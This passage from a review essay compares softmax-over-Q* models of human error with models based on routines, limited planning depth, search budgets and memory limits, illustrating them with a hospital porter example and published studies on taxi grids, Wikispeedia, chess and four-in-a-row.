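People can also be consistent because they rely on routines that they already know. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of someone crossing a city who chooses between walking and taking a taxi, without considering that a friend's bicycle might be faster. In their model, people choose among multi-step routines, as well as single actions, by softmax:

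P(o|s) ∝ exp(β Q(s,o))

Here o is a single action or a routine such as "go to the station". Like LaMar's, the values assume that the person will keep choosing with the same β afterwards. A routine can therefore be a sensible choice even when it takes longer than the best route.

Suppose a porter can reach a ward directly in four minutes, or through the lobby in six. The direct route has five junctions, and each time the porter reaches one, they have a one-in-three chance of taking a wrong turn, which wastes a minute and leads back to the same junction. Wrong turns add an average of half a minute per junction, so the direct route takes this porter 6.5 minutes. If the porter knows the way through the lobby by heart, that route is half a minute faster. Softmax over Q* would treat choosing the lobby as a two-minute mistake, because Q* is calculated as if the porter would make no errors on the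 direct route.

The observer sees only individual steps, so a walk to the lobby could be one routine or a series of separate decisions. The observer therefore has to add up the probabilities of all the ways to divide the record into routines and single steps.

Cundy and Filan tested this on a simulated taxi driver in a five-by-five grid. Moving to a new square normally carried a one-point penalty, but up to five squares had no penalty, and the observer had to work out which. The driver used routines that led close to the passenger's stop, but not always by the best route. After five trips, the method that allowed for routines gave the true set of penalty-free squares a probability of 0.55. Ordinary softmax gave it less than 0.03, because it treated the driver's detours as evidence of which squares had no penalty. The first method did not start with the driver's actual routines, only the information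 that there were at most three, each leading to one of 16 squares, which leaves 697 possible sets.

Cundy and Filan also used thousands of games of *Wikispeedia*, in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. They assumed that players have routines for reaching popular articles, such as those on the United States or Europe. The model had to pick a player's real target over another article at the same distance, so guessing would be right half the time. Allowing for routines raised its accuracy from 62% to 66%.

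Without routines, changing β made almost no difference to how well the model fitted these games, so β gave little information about the players. The best fit had about 150 routines, with β at 0.4 for choosing between routines and 3.0 for the clicks within them. A player could therefore be good at getting to the article on Europe but poor at deciding whether to go there. Cundy and Filan fitted these values to all the players together, so the values don't show how much individual players differ.

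### The risk of explaining every error

All these models need more data than plain softmax, and the kind of data also matters. Suppose a porter passes 20 two-way junctions once each. There are about a million fixed policies for these junctions, and one of them matches the porter's choices exactly. An observer who picks that policy afterwards will conclude that the porter is perfectly reliable, even if the porter tossed a coin at every junction.

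A second pass through the same situations can separate habits from slips. Under the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, the chance of repeating a choice seen once is 75%. If the porter repeats all 20 choices, the second pass is about 3,300 times as probable under the habit model as under coin-tossing. If the porter repeats only ten, it is about one-eighteenth as probable. A model that spreads its probability over many policies therefore fits worse when people are inconsistent, but the observer can detect this only by seeing them in the same situation more than once.

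The risk is greater when researchers add strategies after looking at the data. Jain and colleagues read the click sequences one by one and added a new strategy whenever no existing one fitted, until they had accounted for every sequence. They classified sequences with no apparent pattern as random clicking. The resulting 79 strategies were bound to fit these sequences well. In three other versions of the task, each click was still four to six times as probable under the best-fitting strategy as under random choice. This result is better evidence, although choosing the best of so many strategies for each round would improve the fit even for someone who had no strategy.

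Using fewer strategies can cause the opposite problem, grouping different behaviours together. In one of Skirzyński and colleagues' groups, the description "do not click" matched the softmax policy almost perfectly but fitted people's real clicks badly. They estimate that their method may have ignored up to 30% of people's clicks. It also missed one of the three most important strategies, used in about 6% of rounds, because its vocabulary for describing strategies had no term for the second-highest reward.

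Computing time also limits inference about routines. A record of 20 steps can be divided into consecutive pieces in 524,288 ways, and Cundy and Filan left out longer games because they were too slow to analyse. The observer could avoid listing every division by keeping a running total of the probability of reaching each step, but would still have to work out which routines the person knows. The number of possible sets of routines doubles with each routine added to the candidates.

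Skirzyński and colleagues limited the complexity of their strategies partly because a longer list might explain choices that were random. They suggest that future work choose the number of strategies by cross-validation, fitting the strategies to some of the records and testing them on the rest. A strategy that only describes one person's past slips should then predict the remaining records badly.

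## Skill as depth of planning

A porter may take a slow route because they didn't think far enough ahead. Under softmax over Q*, however, the porter knows exactly how good each exit is but chooses unreliably. An alternative is to define skill as the amount of planning a person does. Less skilled people then choose the best option they have found, but they stop planning too early.

Ortega and Braun also interpret β as a limit on thinking, but their formula leaves out how much calculation it takes to find the best option. A model of limited planning can include this.

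### Looking two minutes ahead

Suppose a porter knows the building but plans only two minutes of each trip, and guesses the rest from the straight-line distance to the ward. A junction has three exits:

| Exit | Guess for the rest of the trip | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 3 min | 5 min | 5 min |
| Basement | 4 min | 6 min | 6 min |
| Courtyard | 1 min | 3 min | 7 min |

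This porter always takes the courtyard, although it is the slowest exit. After two minutes he reaches a wall with the ward just behind it, but walking round the wall takes another five minutes. Someone who looked four minutes ahead would see that the path leads away along the wall, and would take the main corridor.

Softmax over Q* spreads the errors over both slower exits. At β = 1 it gives the main corridor 67%, the basement 24% and the courtyard 9%. The courtyard is the least likely exit at any β above 0, and at β = 0 its probability is still only a third.

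The two ideas fit into one formula. Write Q_d(s,a) for the value an action seems to have after the person looks d steps ahead and guesses the rest. Then

P(a|s) ∝ exp(β Q_d(s,a))

If d is large enough to reach the ward by every route, Q_d equals Q* and the model is the ordinary softmax model. If β is very large and d is small, the person makes few random errors but many predictable ones.

A firm habit would also explain why the porter keeps using the courtyard, but planning depth predicts choices in places the porter has never been. Suppose the porter passes 20 two-way junctions once each, and chooses correctly at the ten where two minutes of planning are enough to find the better exit, but wrongly at the ten where the worse exit looks better for the first two minutes. If every wrong exit adds a minute, the best non-negative softmax estimate is β = 0, which gives this record a probability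 of about one in a million. The habit model does no better, because the porter never visits the same junction twice. A model with two minutes of planning and a 5% chance of a slip gives the record a probability of 36%.

This result depends on the misleading junctions, so researchers who want to measure depth have to design tasks that include them. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* describes one such task. Participants trace a path through a grid to collect every gem without using any point twice. Always going to the nearest gem works in some grids, but in others it leads to a dead end, and participants have to plan up to eight gems ahead.

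### Inferring when a search stopped

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, estimate from people's choices how much they computed. The budget is the number of steps a search runs before the person acts. It is latent, meaning that the observer can't see it, and it can change from one decision to the next. To predict an action, the observer averages over the possible budgets:

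P(a|s) = Σ p(b) × P(a|s,b)

Here b is the budget and p(b) describes how often the person, or a group of similar people, uses each budget. If a porter looks two minutes ahead on 60% of trips and four minutes ahead on the rest, the model predicts the courtyard 60% of the time, the main corridor 40% and the basement never, a pattern that no value of β gives.

The method needs an anytime algorithm, which improves its answer step by step and can return its current answer whenever it is stopped. A search to depth 20 first goes through depths 1 to 19, so one run gives the predictions for all 20 budgets.

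Jacob and colleagues tested the method on routes, descriptions of colours and chess moves. The table shows how often each model's prediction was right:

| Test | Separate budgets for | Budget model | Rival model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next move in a maze | each agent | 44% | 20% |
| Colour the speaker meant | levels of player skill | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Colour the speaker meant | levels of difficulty | 82.7% | 83.5% |
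| Colour the listener chose | levels of player skill | 83.1% | 82.3% |
| Colour the listener chose | levels of difficulty | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| Next chess move | player ratings | 44.17% | 43.77% |
| Next chess move | opponent ratings | 44.17% | 43.84% |
| Next chess move | time limits | 44.15% | 43.61% |

The rival is a softmax model in the first five rows. In the chess rows it is another search model.

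The only large difference is in the mazes, where the agents were simulated. Five agents searched for the best of five exits, each looking 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The budget model recovered these depths almost perfectly, while the fitted β hardly differed between agents. But the agents followed the budget model exactly, so the test shows only that the estimation works when the model is true.

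The softmax baseline also seems unusually weak. It was right 20% of the time, while guessing among four directions would be right 25% of the time. As printed, its formula values a move by the best exit the agent can still reach afterwards, with no penalty for distance. If the agent can turn round, every move has the same value, so β can't affect the predictions.

The colour test used 46,994 rounds of a game between people. A speaker sees three colour patches and describes one so that a listener can pick it out. A literal speaker calls a purple patch "purple". A speaker who thinks about the listener may call it "blue" if one of the other patches is a more typical purple. The budget is the number of steps of such reasoning.

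The models were nearly tied, and softmax was slightly ahead when the researchers grouped the rounds by difficulty. A model with no reasoning about the listener identified the speaker's colour 83.3% of the time, so there was little left to explain. The fitted budgets were still easier to interpret than the fitted values of β. They suggested that speakers reasoned about the listener only in the hardest rounds, and that the least successful pairs of players never did.

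For chess, the researchers trained a neural network on about 6 million moves from Lichess to suggest likely human moves and predict results. A search then explores the continuations, and the budget is the number of positions it examines. The rival model instead adjusts how closely the search follows the network's first suggestions, so the chess test doesn't compare budgets with softmax over engine values. The budget model leads by only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. On the test set of 12,040 moves, 0.4 points is about 50 moves, and the paper gives no margin of error.

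The inferred budgets were larger for players with higher Elo ratings, against stronger opponents and in slower games. However, the study fitted one distribution of budgets to each of three rating bands (800 to 1000, 1400 to 1600 and 2000 to 2200). The budgets put these bands in the right order, but the study does not show that a budget fitted to one player's moves would reveal that player's rating. Regan and Haworth tested their estimates more strictly, by checking whether they matched actual Elo numbers.

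### Inferring goals from unfinished plans

People rarely plan a whole task before they start. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model someone who plans part of the way, carries out that part and then plans again.

In one of their examples, an agent wants a blue gem behind locked doors. It uses its only key on the first door because that brings it closer to the gem, without noticing that it needed to collect two more keys first. This puts the gem out of reach, so for an agent with that goal the move has a much lower Q* than the best action. If the gap is 10 and β is 1, softmax over Q* gives the move a probability of at most about 1 in 22,000, and an observer using this model concludes that the agent wants something else. If the observer instead models the agent as a planner that may stop searching too soon, the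 blue gem remains a plausible goal, because such a planner could easily make this move.

The modelled agent works as follows:

1. It draws a random search budget, which is the number of states it will examine. After each state it continues with probability q, and it stops after r failures to continue. With r = 2 and q = 0.95, it examines 38 states on average.
2. It searches with a noisy version of A*, the method used in the kitting study. States that seem to lie on a cheap route are more likely to come next.
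3. When the budget runs out, it follows the plan to the last state it selected.
4. It plans again when it reaches the end of the plan or meets something unexpected.

Randomness enters at the first two steps, so it affects what the agent considers. Once the agent has a plan, it follows it exactly.

The observer uses a particle filter in which each guess combines a goal with a partial plan. It extends a plan only when the agent has reached the end of that plan, so it does not have to work out in advance the best way to reach every possible goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that the method inferred goals better than a softmax-based form of inverse reinforcement learning, often with orders of magnitude less computation.

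They also describe the method's inferences as human-like, because they shift sharply when the agent does something informative, such as picking up a key that it would not need for the red gem. Alanqary and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the mistakes of boundedly rational agents within a Bayesian theory of mind*, added mistaken goals and slips of action to this kind of model, and report that it matched people's guesses about an agent's goal better than the alternatives they tested. These comparisons concern how people interpret someone else's behaviour, so they don't show that the person acting plans this way.

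The observer averages over the search budget to find the goal, much as Ramachandran and Amir used β, so the budget isn't a measure of skill here either. To measure skill, the observer would have to know the goal and estimate r and q for each person.

### Planning depth and expertise

van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, did estimate individual planning depth, and they followed it while people learned. They used a version of noughts and crosses on a board of four by nine squares, in which the first player to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, so nobody can plan it to the end, but its rules are simple enough for a detailed model of each player.

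The model scores a position by counting features, such as three pieces in a row with a free fourth square, and multiplying each count by a weight. It then searches ahead, always extending the line of play that currently looks best for both sides, and discards moves that look much worse than the best one. Planning depth is the length of that best line when the search stops.

Several other parts of the model can cause errors:

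- It overlooks each feature on the board with a certain probability, which represents a lapse of attention.
- It adds random noise to its score for each position.
- It occasionally plays a completely random move.

A player who overlooks a feature may miss an immediate threat while planning well elsewhere on the board, whereas a shallow planner sees the immediate threat but misses a combination several moves away. Noise mainly affects choices between moves of similar value. Van Opheusden and colleagues report that players' choices are enough to estimate depth and lapses reliably.

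This model has the same scale problem as softmax. Doubling the noise has the same effect on choices as halving all the feature weights and the threshold for discarding moves. The amount of noise therefore could not be estimated separately, and its standard deviation was fixed at 1.

Thirty people played against computer opponents in five sessions. From the first session to the last, their planning depth rose by about one move and their chance of overlooking a feature fell by about five percentage points. They gained 90 Elo points on average, with a standard error of 26. In the model, deeper planning accounts for 36 of these points and fewer lapses of attention for 46. The quality of the feature weights fell slightly, which lowered ratings by about 7 points.

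Records from 1,000 users of a mobile version show the same two trends over their first 100 games. These users' feature weights, which started out worse than those of the laboratory players, also improved.

When the researchers fitted the model to a player's moves, it also gave some indication of how long the player would think, with an average correlation of 0.35. The squares it visited in its search resembled the squares people looked at, with a correlation of 0.54. A softmax model of the final choice doesn't predict how long people think or where they look.

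In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Their estimated planning depth was about 0.6 moves greater at 20 seconds than at 5, as expected if depth measures computation, but they didn't play any better. According to the model, they also overlooked more features when they had more time, which cancelled the benefit. A person can therefore plan further ahead without becoming more skilled overall.

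Estimated planning depth rises with expertise, but the depth itself is less certain than this trend. The model estimates a depth of four to six moves for most players, more than they reported and more than earlier studies found. It often keeps searching after its choice has settled, and a version that stops sooner gives lower estimates, which also rise with expertise.

In *Searching for answers*, a commentary on the study, Gobet and Waters (2023) note that psychologists have long debated whether experts search further or recognise more patterns. The two may work together. Van Opheusden and colleagues found that experienced players were better at reconstructing the features used in the study's model, and suggest that faster recognition lets a player examine more positions in the same time. Beginners may rely on much simpler reasoning. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new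 games* compares a search of about five moves, based on the four-in-a-row model, with an "Intuitive Gamer" that uses a simpler value function and less search.

### Memory limits and levels of reasoning

Planning depth is one of several limits that could replace random noise in a choice model. Computational rationality is the theory that people choose as well as they can, given their goals, their surroundings and the limits of their minds. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025; AAAI 2026) uses this theory, with memory as the limit.

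A simulated user has to look at an object in one room and then walk to the matching end of a T-shaped corridor. At every step, the user forgets each sighting with probability θ. If θ is 0.4, a single sighting has a 22% chance of lasting three steps. A user with perfect memory looks once and goes straight to the right place. At θ = 0.4 the user spends longer looking, and at θ = 0.7 they sometimes go back to check. At θ = 1 they guess without looking. Fitting a softmax over Q* that assumes perfect memory would treat the extra looks as wasted steps and give a lower estimate of β, although the looks are sensible for someone who forgets.

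Zhu and colleagues' program estimates θ while the user is moving. For each candidate value, it simulates what the user might remember and how that user would then act. The average error had fallen by 90% after 45 steps and was below 0.01 after 100. In one run with a true θ of 0.4, the program took some time to distinguish 0.4 from 0.6, because the two values produce similar behaviour. Zhu and colleagues also trained an assistant to use these estimates. It did not intervene with users who had good memories, reminded moderately forgetful users of what they had seen, and told the most forgetful where to go.

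All the users were simulated and followed the assumed memory model. The program was also given the rules of the corridor and had to learn a separate policy for each θ in advance. The model keeps softmax as its final step, with β fixed at 3, so it adds a cause of error without removing the random noise.

When a person and a robot control something together, the person's reasoning about the robot can also be limited. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) uses a level-k model, in which each level is the best response to a partner at the level below. A person at the lowest level ignores the robot. At the next level, the person expects a robot that has adapted to someone who ignores it. The researchers computed five such policies for the person.

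During the task, the robot predicts the next movement under each policy and compares the predictions with what happens. A softmax formula gives higher probabilities to policies with smaller accumulated errors. Here the formula describes the robot's confidence in each policy, and its parameter does not measure how reliably the person acts.

The researchers tested this only in simulation. In a standard control problem, the estimates came close to the true mixture of levels within eight seconds. For a simulated person who mostly used level 3, the true and estimated shares of that level were both 56%. The method was less accurate with a simulated two-jointed robot arm. After 60 seconds it identified the most common level in all three test cases, but in one case it estimated that level's share at 36% when the true share was 83%. The simulated people used the same five policies that were in the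 robot's model, and the robot was given their goal. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't identify behaviour outside those five policies.

A higher level doesn't always mean higher skill. The model would assign the lowest level even to a person who handles the arm expertly but ignores the robot.

### Choosing between depth and noise

A supervisor can infer planning depth from very little data if the tasks are well chosen. Suppose one porter plans two minutes ahead and another four, and each slips 5% of the time. At a junction where these depths favour different exits, one turn towards the deeper planner's exit makes the deeper planner 19 times as likely as the shallower one, and two make it 361 times as likely. At a junction where both depths favour the same exit, the supervisor can't tell the depths apart, however many choices they watch. The supervisor can estimate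 β from any junction where the exits differ in value. β is also a single number, while the full four-in-a-row model has ten parameters for each player.

The amount of computation needed depends on the task. Softmax over Q* requires a planner to solve the whole task, which may be impossible in a game like chess, but once that is done, evaluating each new β takes almost no time. A limited search doesn't have to solve the whole task, but if the search is random, the observer may need to run it many times to estimate the probability of a single action.

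Depth is easier to act on than β. If the supervisor learns that a porter plans two minutes ahead, they can put up a sign at the courtyard. If they learn that the porter has a low β, they know only that the porter often chooses badly. Depth also has a natural unit, while β depends on how the observer measures value.

That advantage disappears if the observer assumes the wrong algorithm. Suppose another porter also plans only two minutes ahead, but knows about the wall and correctly estimates that the trip takes five more minutes from the courtyard. This porter takes the main corridor, as would someone who plans four minutes ahead but relies on straight-line distance. An observer who assumes everyone relies on straight-line distance will mistake this porter's better knowledge for deeper planning. An observer using softmax over Q* can't make this mistake, because that model includes no assumptions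 about how the porter reached the decision.

Softmax is the simpler choice when the cause of a person's mistakes is unknown. A supervisor can start by estimating β, then check whether the porter's mistakes cluster at junctions where the wrong exit looks good at first. If they do, a planning model should predict his turns at new junctions better than β alone. If the mistakes are scattered, as they would be for someone who is tired or distracted, estimating a search depth adds work without improving the predictions.
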